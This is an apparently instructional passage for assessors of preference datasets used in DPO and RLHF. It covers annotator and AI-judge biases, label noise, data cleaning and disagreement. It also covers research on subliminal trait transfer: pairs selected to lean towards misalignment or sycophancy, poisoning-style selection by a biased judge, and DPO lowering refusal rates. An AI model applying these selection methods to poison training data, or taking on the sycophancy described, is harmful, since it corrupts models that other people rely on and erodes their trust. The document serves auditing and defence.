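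Not every preference for length is a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which reducing the influence of length also reduced accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer response. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, argues that many style effects reflect how people judge text rather than annotation errors. The informative cases for an assessor are those where style and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such pairs from a public set of votes, keeping those in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and had at least as much formatting.

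#### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether human labelers favor it. An AI grader judged whether the claims in each user's message were valid, then rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 test items.

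The table shows the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable, equally agreeable or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share. The last two columns show the gap for each of two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | More | Equal | Less | Gap | Gap: valid factual claims | Gap: invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
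| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with people who were right. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is the exception, because its voters strongly favoured agreement even with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap there also grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. An average over a whole dataset would hide these differences.

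Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a formal analysis in which Shapira and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more sycophantic when the learned reward is higher, on average, for responses that endorse the user's view. The same paper suggests that strain on annotators may change what they reward, and proposes a way to audit for this effect.

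#### Confident tone

There is less evidence on bias toward a confident tone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", in which annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer, as a common source of error but doesn't measure it. JudgeBiasBench, one of the tests used in *BiasReducer*, has a separate section on assertive language, so an assessor can test a reward model or AI judge for this bias. Sometimes the instructions themselves call for confidence, as the honesty prompt for the Apertus 1.5 judge did.

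#### Differences between groups

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records how 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, rated responses from 21 models. The models' ranking changed with the raters' location. One model dropped four places among people in the United States, another dropped seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied widely. Groups also talked about different topics, but people still disagreed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

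In PRISM, American participants chose even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. The researchers also simulated letting small groups pick one model for everyone. Models chosen by 100 white Americans seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by a representative 100, but they left non-white people worse off.

Country averages miss much of the disagreement. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses written to express different values. Preferences varied substantially within every country. The English responses of 21 language models covered a much narrower range and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

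Other research finds more agreement between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 annotations on how people should act in various situations, and annotators of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured a given trait at similar rates. But most annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and groups with the same average can still disagree about individual cases. Demographic differences probably depend on the subject, so an assessor should measure them on the developer's own prompts.

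### Biases of AI judges

AI judges often agree with each other more than people do, but that may be because they share a bias. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compare research ideas. The two judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Most human disagreements involved a tie, and directly opposed verdicts were rare in both groups. Reversing the order of the ideas also affected the judges. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders only 72% to 76% of the time.

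Having an AI judge label the same data twice is a poor test of the labels' quality. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than human annotators when it annotated the same 50 research papers twice, but warns that a model can repeat the same systematic bias each time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found such a bias in their AI judges, which preferred the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

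A judge's instructions can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher under the rules that emphasised the values than under those that suppressed them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so an assessor should read the scoring rules and not assume that kind-sounding values cause sycophancy.

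### Label noise and DPO

Researchers often call labels noisy when they disagree with some trusted standard. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put typical noise rates at 20% to 40%. To measure the effect on DPO, they treated a large reward model's labels as correct, then corrupted a chosen share of them. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue and measured how often the same reward model scored its responses higher after DPO than before.

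Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, when the labels were completely random. Raising β did not help. Three kinds of noise reduced performance by similar amounts, but none systematically favoured one type of response, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors caused by length or tone.

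#### What noise-robust losses assume

Some methods correct the loss for noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a version called rDPO, which assumes that every label has the same probability, ε, of being the wrong way round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as:

loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(as labelled) − ε · L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary DPO loss. In the earlier landlord example, with a margin of 0.5, L is 0.474 as labelled and 0.974 with the responses reversed. If ε is 0.2, the rDPO loss is 0.307 for the correct label and 1.141 for the wrong one. The average of these two losses, weighted by their probabilities of 80% and 20%, is 0.474, the same as the loss without noise.

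The correction works only if a single true preference exists, errors don't depend on content, and the developer knows ε. When these conditions fail, it can do harm. In the example with the mild majority and the strong minority, setting ε to 0.2 treats many of the minority's sincere votes as mistakes. A's lead grows from 0.20 to 0.34, even though B has the higher average utility.

The right value of ε is also uncertain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation, well below the range that Gao and colleagues report. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a single error rate can replace two different ones if the better response is equally likely to be in either position. The two rates might differ, for example, because annotators are more likely to err when the better response comes second. The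 proof therefore covers a bias towards the first response, but not one towards the longer response.

#### Cleaning the data

Developers can also try to remove bad labels before training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in their PrefCleanBench benchmark. Some methods used an AI judge or reward models to find suspect labels, and others used simple measures of quality, such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original and the cleaned data, and scored the results with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

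The most consistent method scored each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them ranked the two responses in the opposite order from the label. Reversing the suspect labels instead usually gave worse results. The table shows the average reward after DPO.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 |
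| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 |

Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague or incomplete prompts, which reversing the label doesn't fix. Some of the labels were also already correct. Removing the suspect pairs did not always help with other models and losses. With the CPO loss, it reduced the average reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.920 to 4.305.

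*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO beat ordinary DPO, but in Yeh and Li's PrefCleanBench tests on uncleaned data, rDPO had a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Different experimental settings may explain some of the discrepancy.

As Yeh and Li acknowledge, nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong, so the benchmark can't show how many of the removed labels were errors. The reward models that removed them may have filtered out minority preferences instead, and the reward model that scored the results may have similar biases. An assessor should ask for the removed pairs and check whose votes they contained.

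### What individual votes reveal

The more a developer keeps about each vote, the more an assessor can calculate.

| What the developer kept | What an assessor can calculate |
|---|---|
| One label per pair | Which features tend to win, but not how much annotators disagreed about a pair |
| Every vote, without annotator identifiers | How often annotators disagree, and on which pairs |
| Every vote, with identifiers | Each annotator's habits, and whether the same people are often in the minority |
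| Identifiers linked to profiles | Differences between groups, such as countries or ages |
| Repeated votes by the same annotator | How much disagreement is lasting and how much is random |
| Votes that allow ties or abstentions | How often a forced choice would have hidden a lack of preference |

An assessor who has every annotator's vote can separate unanimous pairs from divided ones, as *PLC-DPO* (2026) does for the 10,461 pairs in the MultiPref dataset. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another test, for HelpSteer3, that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether strong preferences among the others predict that person's vote. This test would probably overstate agreement because HelpSteer3 was filtered.

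Public datasets rarely include everything listed in the table. HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt and does not link labels to individuals. *MixDPO* (2026) uses it as a comparison case with relatively uniform preferences, but notes that the missing details make disagreement harder to observe. PRISM identifies its participants, but only one person rated each prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

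If a dataset includes only the majority label, a 2–1 vote looks the same as a 3–0 vote. Majority voting also exaggerates the preference that DPO learns. If 80% of annotators prefer a certain kind of response, a majority of three will choose it 89.6% of the time, and its implicit reward margin grows from 1.39 to 2.15.

### Separating error from lasting disagreement

Some disagreement is error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) distinguishes self-contradictory labels, such as a chosen response rated lower than the rejected one, from legitimate differences in judgement. People also change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, they picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" verdicts were less stable than "much better"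 ones. The figure is rough because so few people took part, but it suggests that a single vote can be a poor record of even one person's preference.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research in which disagreement reflects ambiguity or differences in values, so treating all of it as error would also be wrong. Anonymous votes can't show why annotators disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split could come from people choosing at random, from two camps with firm opposing views, or from people who see no difference but have to pick one.

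Repeated labelling can distinguish the first two. An assessor needs the rate at which two different annotators disagree on a pair and the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier vote. Saravanan and colleagues show that:

disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

Here τ measures lasting disagreement as the variance between annotators in their average vote, with votes counted as +1 or −1. In the two-group example, 55% of annotators always choose A and 45% always choose B. Two random annotators disagree 49.5% of the time, but nobody ever disagrees with themselves, so τ is 0.99. If instead every annotator chooses A at random 55% of the time, two random annotators still disagree 49.5% of the time, but annotators also disagree with themselves at that rate, so τ is 0. The pooled labels are identical in both cases. To detect annotators who see no difference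 between A and B, the developer has to give them a way to report that.

The formula assumes that an annotator's two votes are independent apart from that person's stable preference. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make τ too high. Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting repeat labels on a smaller sample, so a developer need not repeat every label.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their votes with everyone else's. It assumes that every pair has one true preference, so it could rate someone with a consistent minority view as unreliable. Repeated votes would show that this person is consistent, but not that they are right. An annotator who believes that every landlord must repay double within fourteen days will choose the confident response every time,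 and only checking the law will reveal the mistake.

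## Effects of preference data that reading it does not reveal

An assessor can read thousands of preference pairs, list their features, compare the annotators' votes, and still miss part of what a model will learn from the dataset. Pairs that look ordinary can change how a model behaves on a subject that none of them mentions.

The best-known example involves supervised fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model with a hidden trait, such as a love of owls, wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers took on the trait. The trait generally did not transfer when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Later work on preference pairs found effects that do cross between models, so taking data only from unrelated models may not avoid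 the problem.

### How small leanings add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation. The instruction "You really love owls" makes some responses more probable and others less, including responses about rent deposits. For any preference pair, they measure how far the instruction favours the chosen response over the rejected one:

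leaning = [ log π(y⁺ | x, s) − log π(y⁻ | x, s) ] − [ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) ]

Here s is the instruction, and the terms without s are the model's probabilities without it. Suppose that without the instruction, the cautious response in the landlord pair has a log-probability of −60 and the confident one −58, a difference of −2.0. With the owl instruction, these become −60.5 and −58.7, a difference of −1.8. The difference has risen by 0.2, so the pair has a leaning of +0.2 towards owls, although its content has nothing to do with owls.

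The formula has the same form as the gap between log-ratios in the DPO loss, with the instructed model in place of the trained one. With a β of 0.1, a model that behaved as if it had the owl instruction would therefore have a loss of 0.683 on this pair instead of 0.693. One pair makes almost no difference, and in ordinary data most of the effect cancels because some pairs lean towards owls and others lean away. If 10,000 pairs each leaned by 0.2 in random directions, they would typically total about 20 either way, compared with 2,000 if they all leaned towards owls.

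Adding leanings makes sense because of a regularity in language models, which gives the "log-linear" account its name. One list of roughly ten thousand numbers can represent an instruction, and another list of the same length can represent a prompt with its response. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives approximately the log-probability of the response. Each instruction then corresponds to a direction, and each preference pair pushes the model slightly along or against it. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, state two further assumptions: fine-tuning mainly moves the model's default position and leaves the lists for responses almost unchanged, and different models have similar lists for the same responses. If the second assumption holds, pairs selected with one model should also affect another.

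*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) gives a theorem for DPO. If a model comes close to minimising the DPO loss on pairs selected because they lean towards an instruction, the changes in its preferences correlate with those the instruction would have caused in the reference model. The theorem does not guarantee a visible change in behaviour, so the size of the effect has to be measured experimentally.

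### Experiments with selected pairs

Aden-Ali and colleagues took Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, and had Olmo 2 7B measure each pair's leaning towards a chosen instruction. They kept the top tenth, removed pairs directly related to the instruction, and trained models on the rest with DPO. They tried three kinds of instruction:

- **Love an animal.** They removed every pair that mentioned the animal. The trained models still brought it up in answers to general questions. In one of Shetty's examples, advice on budgeting compares large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes.
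- **Respond in another language.** All the training pairs were in English, but a model trained on the pairs selected for Spanish responded in Spanish.
- **Act as an evil ruler.** The trained models gave more responses that an AI judge classed as misaligned.

The effects also transferred between model families. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a slide summary of the work, lists results for student models other than Olmo 2 in the animal and misalignment experiments. Hu, Koyejo and Potts later repeated the method with a smaller Olmo 2 model, which selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy or misalignment. DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait more than DPO on randomly selected pairs did.

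The animal and language results are the clearest evidence that the trait was not visible in the pairs, because anyone can search for the word "elephant" or for Spanish text. Deciding which pairs are "directly related" to being an evil ruler is much harder. Even a careful filter can miss something. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered ordinary questions, and an AI judge removed every answer that seemed to hint at the preference. The preference still passed to other models. Investigators later found subtle traces of it in the remaining text, and people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading that text.

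### A biased judge of neutral responses

Pairs' leanings can be made to agree by selecting the pairs or by having a judge decide which response to label "chosen". Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested the second method in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, using one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the student and another as the judge. The student, which had no bias, wrote five continuations of a number sequence for each prompt. The judge was instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. The continuation whose probability this instruction raised most became the chosen response, and the one whose probability it raised least, or lowered most, became the rejected one. Each pair therefore had the largest leaning that the five continuations allowed.

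They trained the student with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs and trained a second model on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They trained a third model, the control, on an unbiased judge's labels. All three then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The shifts in the table are changes in average preference for the target animal compared with the control. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model with the original labels favoured the target more than the model with reversed labels did; chance would be 50%.

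| Target | Shift, original labels | Shift, reversed labels | Difference | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

Labels on meaningless numbers thus changed the student's preference for cats and lions, but hardly for pandas. The abstract's statement that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds of training was true of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. With DPO, a second round reduced the difference to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas. After that round, the panda model with reversed labels favoured the target on more questions than the one with the original labels.

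Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as a single bit per pair, but this judge also determined which two of five responses the pair contained. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five, which is about 4.3 bits. In a further experiment, the judge did supply only one bit per pair, because the student wrote two responses and the judge picked the one it preferred, as AI judges normally do. When the judge's bias came only from its instruction, the results were reversed for all three animals. The model with the original labels favoured the target more on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had the instruction and had also been trained to love the animal, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas.

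These percentages are less certain than they look. The 50 questions are rewordings of one another, so a small chance difference between two training runs could shift nearly all the answers in the same direction. The researchers also picked the three animals because the judge already showed some preference for them, so the experiment can't show what share of traits would pass from judge to student. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, which calls such transfer fragile, offers a statistical tool to guard against this kind of selection. For now, there is good evidence that labels can carry a hidden trait when someone computes them from a biased model's probabilities, but weak evidence that an ordinary AI judge would pass one on.

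### Searching for the instruction behind the data

If the leanings in a dataset agree with some instruction, an assessor can try to work backwards to it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this with a method called SALVE. It looks for the system prompt that would best explain the data if the model's weights stayed as they were:

1. Put a "soft prompt", a series of adjustable vectors, where the system prompt would normally go. For preference data, adjust the vectors to reduce the DPO loss on the pairs.
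2. Ask the same model to state its system prompt. The model turns the vectors, which nobody can read, into sentences.
3. Build the prompt one sentence at a time. In each round, try 64 possible continuations as real system prompts, measure the loss on 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

An assessor then reads the prompt with the lowest loss. On number sequences from teacher models that favor a particular animal, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other methods, which search for a prompt without asking the model to state it, never identified the right animal.

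For preference data, Hu and colleagues used the pairs they had selected for sycophancy and misalignment. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five predictions about how training would change the model, and an AI judge scored the prompt by checking whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost all the models, at least one of the three runs produced a high-scoring prompt. One prompt recovered from the misalignment data begins "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". On randomly selected pairs, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts with scores near zero.

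The random control matters because a method that produced sinister instructions from every dataset would be useless. But the judge knew which trait to look for, which a real assessor would not. The assessor would also have to decide which of the three prompts from three runs to believe, and the prompts contain made-up details. One recovered from the sycophancy data contains a promise to give only compliments, then a warning that the speaker is "very judgmental about carbs". A finding from SALVE is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the trained model.

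A positive result also doesn't mean the model will acquire the trait. SALVE recovered the teacher's instruction even from number sequences that had barely changed the student. A negative result is even harder to interpret, because one short prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden effect and randomly selected control datasets. The method needs the pairs and a model's weights. That model may not have to be the one the developer trained, because the method also worked on models other than the one that had selected the pairs.

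### The same data under different settings

Feng and colleagues report that regularisation, which developers use to limit how far training changes a model, can strengthen hidden effects. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which trains a small add-on whose "rank" limits the kinds of change it can make. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that loved cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 add-on. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

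In DPO, the setting β controls regularisation, and a larger β makes it stronger. Feng and colleagues selected pairs that leaned towards owls from SHP, a public preference dataset. At a β of 0.02, the student models barely acquired the preference for owls, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it in every version of the model. A second dataset, from Stack Exchange, gave the same result. They hypothesise that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and that regularisation favours simple changes over memorising individual examples.

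The evidence on LoRA rank is less consistent for preference pairs. Feng and colleagues found that low-rank add-ons passed on the trait more strongly than full fine-tuning, but that the add-on's rank often made little difference. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post on the same question, found that the trait grew stronger with rank when the student learned from selected pairs by DPO. Feng and colleagues report each setting at the learning rate that transferred the trait best, so their figures show how strongly the trait can transfer, not how strongly it would in a typical run.

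An assessor can't judge a dataset's hidden effects from the dataset alone. The same pairs may be harmless in one developer's run but harmful in another's, which is another reason to ask for β, the learning rate and the LoRA rank. A test run with a small β could also give false reassurance about a final run with a larger β.

### How often this happens by accident

In most of these experiments, someone chose pairs or labels to produce the effect. Anyone able to influence a preference dataset could do this maliciously, which security researchers call data poisoning, so an assessor should ask who could alter the data as well as what it contains. If no one has chosen the data this way, the effect requires something else to make the leanings in the data agree. The random selections from Tulu 2.5 suggest that these leanings largely cancel out in a mixed dataset.

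Differences between chosen and rejected responses may not cancel out across pairs when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, as in the Olmo 3 pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers trained only on such pairs, the rate was 35%, and when they reversed the labels, it fell to 0.6%.

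The text of the pairs does not reveal this effect. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the user is usually asking for a legitimate update. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by an attribution method barely helped. Among the pairs from the two Qwen models, selecting pairs by how much they leaned towards sycophancy worked little better than selecting at random, as one would expect if almost every pair carried a little of the signal.

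Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. But larger models tend to give in more, so this correlation can't fully separate inherited sycophancy from other effects of learning from a larger model. The reversed labels are stronger evidence that the direction of the comparison matters. Six other preference losses, including KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

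One documented case doesn't show how often such accidents happen, but it indicates where to look first. Tülu 3, whose preference data contains responses from many models, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. A dataset in which one model generated all the preferred responses and another generated all the rejected ones therefore deserves more suspicion than one in which both kinds came from many models.

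An assessor who reads 300 randomly chosen pairs and finds no openly harmful lesson can still be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pairs contain one that they would recognise. But reading more pairs cannot rule out a bias too slight to notice in any one of them. For Olmo 3, it is quicker to ask the public checkpoints from before and after DPO the same questions. This reveals the rise in sycophancy without reading the dataset, but only if the assessor thinks to test for it.

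## Responses and prompts the preference data does not cover

Even a very large preference dataset covers only a tiny part of what users may ask a chat model and what the model may answer. An assessor who finds nothing wrong with the pairs still has to consider how the model behaves outside them. There are three gaps:

- **Uncompared responses.** The model gives an answer that appears in no pair. It might advise the tenant in the landlord example to seize some of the landlord's property, which no annotator had the chance to reject.
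- **Unfamiliar prompts.** Users ask about subjects that the dataset leaves out, such as the deposit on a shop lease.
- **Drift.** The model changes, so the stored pairs no longer resemble what it writes. This happens during preference training and again whenever the developer trains the model further.

### A formal definition of coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* measures how well a dataset covers a model with a ratio:

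C = the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

Here μ(y | x) is the probability that the source of the dataset's responses would write y. If the source writes a response once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model writes it once in 10, the ratio for that response is 100. If the source never writes it, the ratio is infinite.

Global coverage means C stays below some limit for every possible model. Local coverage requires this only of models within a given KL divergence of the reference model. The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a model's implicit reward can be accurate on the reference model's responses while the model does arbitrarily badly on the RLHF objective. Local coverage is enough for RLHF, provided the reward model's scores are bounded, because RLHF calculates its penalty on responses the model itself writes, including any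 strange ones it starts producing.

Global coverage is unattainable for language models. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^50 different ten-token responses, and the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−50 or less. C would have to be at least 10^50 to allow for a model that always wrote that response. DPO often works anyway, because training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. But an assessor can't infer from a good fit to the preference pairs that the model behaves well outside them.

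### What a fixed pair leaves open

A response that never appears in the data provides no preference signal (*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Its probability can still change during training, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1 and depend on the same weights.

The loss also does not fix the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, because it depends only on the gap between their log-ratios. In the earlier landlord example, with a β of 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen (cautious) response and −3 for the rejected (confident) one gave a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 give the same loss, but they make the chosen response about 20 times less likely than it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely.

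Suppose the reference model gave the cautious response 4% of the time and the confident one 6%. All but the shortest real responses are far less probable than this. The table shows where the probability goes in both outcomes.

| | Reference model | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −3 and −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious response (chosen) | 4% | 29.6% | 0.2% |
| Confident response (rejected) | 6% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
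| All other responses | 90% | 70.1% | 99.8% |

In the last column, annotators compared almost none of the responses the model writes. The responses they didn't compare could be better than the cautious response or much worse, and the loss would be the same.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme case. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the preference data contains only one pair, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss is as low as possible for a model that writes A 10% of the time, C 90% of the time and never writes B. RLHF could not produce this model, because its penalty for writing something the reference model never writes would be infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* objects that such examples rely on perfectly one-sided preferences, which imply unbounded scores, but it proves that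 DPO can fail even with bounded scores.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss falls. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

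Direct preference training can make the preferred response less likely, even with a single prompt and one-token responses. When researchers trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was benign because variants such as "yes" replaced it.

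A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and DPO pushes the model's output along the difference between the chosen token's list and the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one's list from the other's removes much of what they share. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated token, or even one with the opposite meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

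CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the internal vectors the model computes while processing the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products. If H⁺ is (2, 1), then H⁺ · H⁺ is 5. A rejected response with H⁻ = (3, 1) has H⁺ · H⁻ = 7, so its CHES is 7 − 5 = 2, while one with H⁻ = (−1, 1) has a CHES of −1 − 5 = −6. A higher score predicts more displacement.

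In a test on the UltraFeedback dataset, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. Training on groups with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

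#### Training a model to refuse

The most worrying experiment involved safety training. Razin and colleagues had the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model preferred refusals to other responses, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, solely to make it refuse.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training resembled teaching a model to prefer "No" over "Never".

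An assessor who read the pairs would have found little warning. Bhalla and colleagues had traced a fall in refusals after DPO to pairs that rewarded compliance, but no pair here ranked compliance above refusal. Checking who wrote the responses would not have revealed a mismatch either, because they came from the model being trained.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept, so this method required discarding at least 85% of this data. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss that rewards the model for imitating the chosen response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

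These are small models from 2024, but displacement persists. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report DPO driving the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue for direct methods. *ACPO* (2026) found it in models that process images as well as text, where the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly under DPO, then fell steadily.

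#### When a fall is harmless

A model can also improve while the chosen responses become less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. The reference model then already writes responses like these, so almost any move away from it makes them less likely. In their experiments, models improved at first as the probability of the chosen responses fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further.

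An example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* shows why the same fall can be good or bad. A model has one adjustable number, θ, and writes responses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ). At the start, θ is 0 and each response has a probability of 33%. The data compares only B and C, and annotators prefer B, so DPO raises θ. At θ = 1, C has fallen to 9% and B to 24%, while A has risen to 67%.

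Suppose C is the confident answer to the tenant and B the cautious one. If in A the model asks where the tenant lives and then gives the right deadline, DPO has produced a better answer than any in the data. If A is a refusal to discuss the law, DPO has made the model too cautious. An assessor has to read A to tell which has happened.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score it optimises while the model's real quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in RLHF. They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second on its labels, and tracked the scores the first model gave as they optimised against the second.

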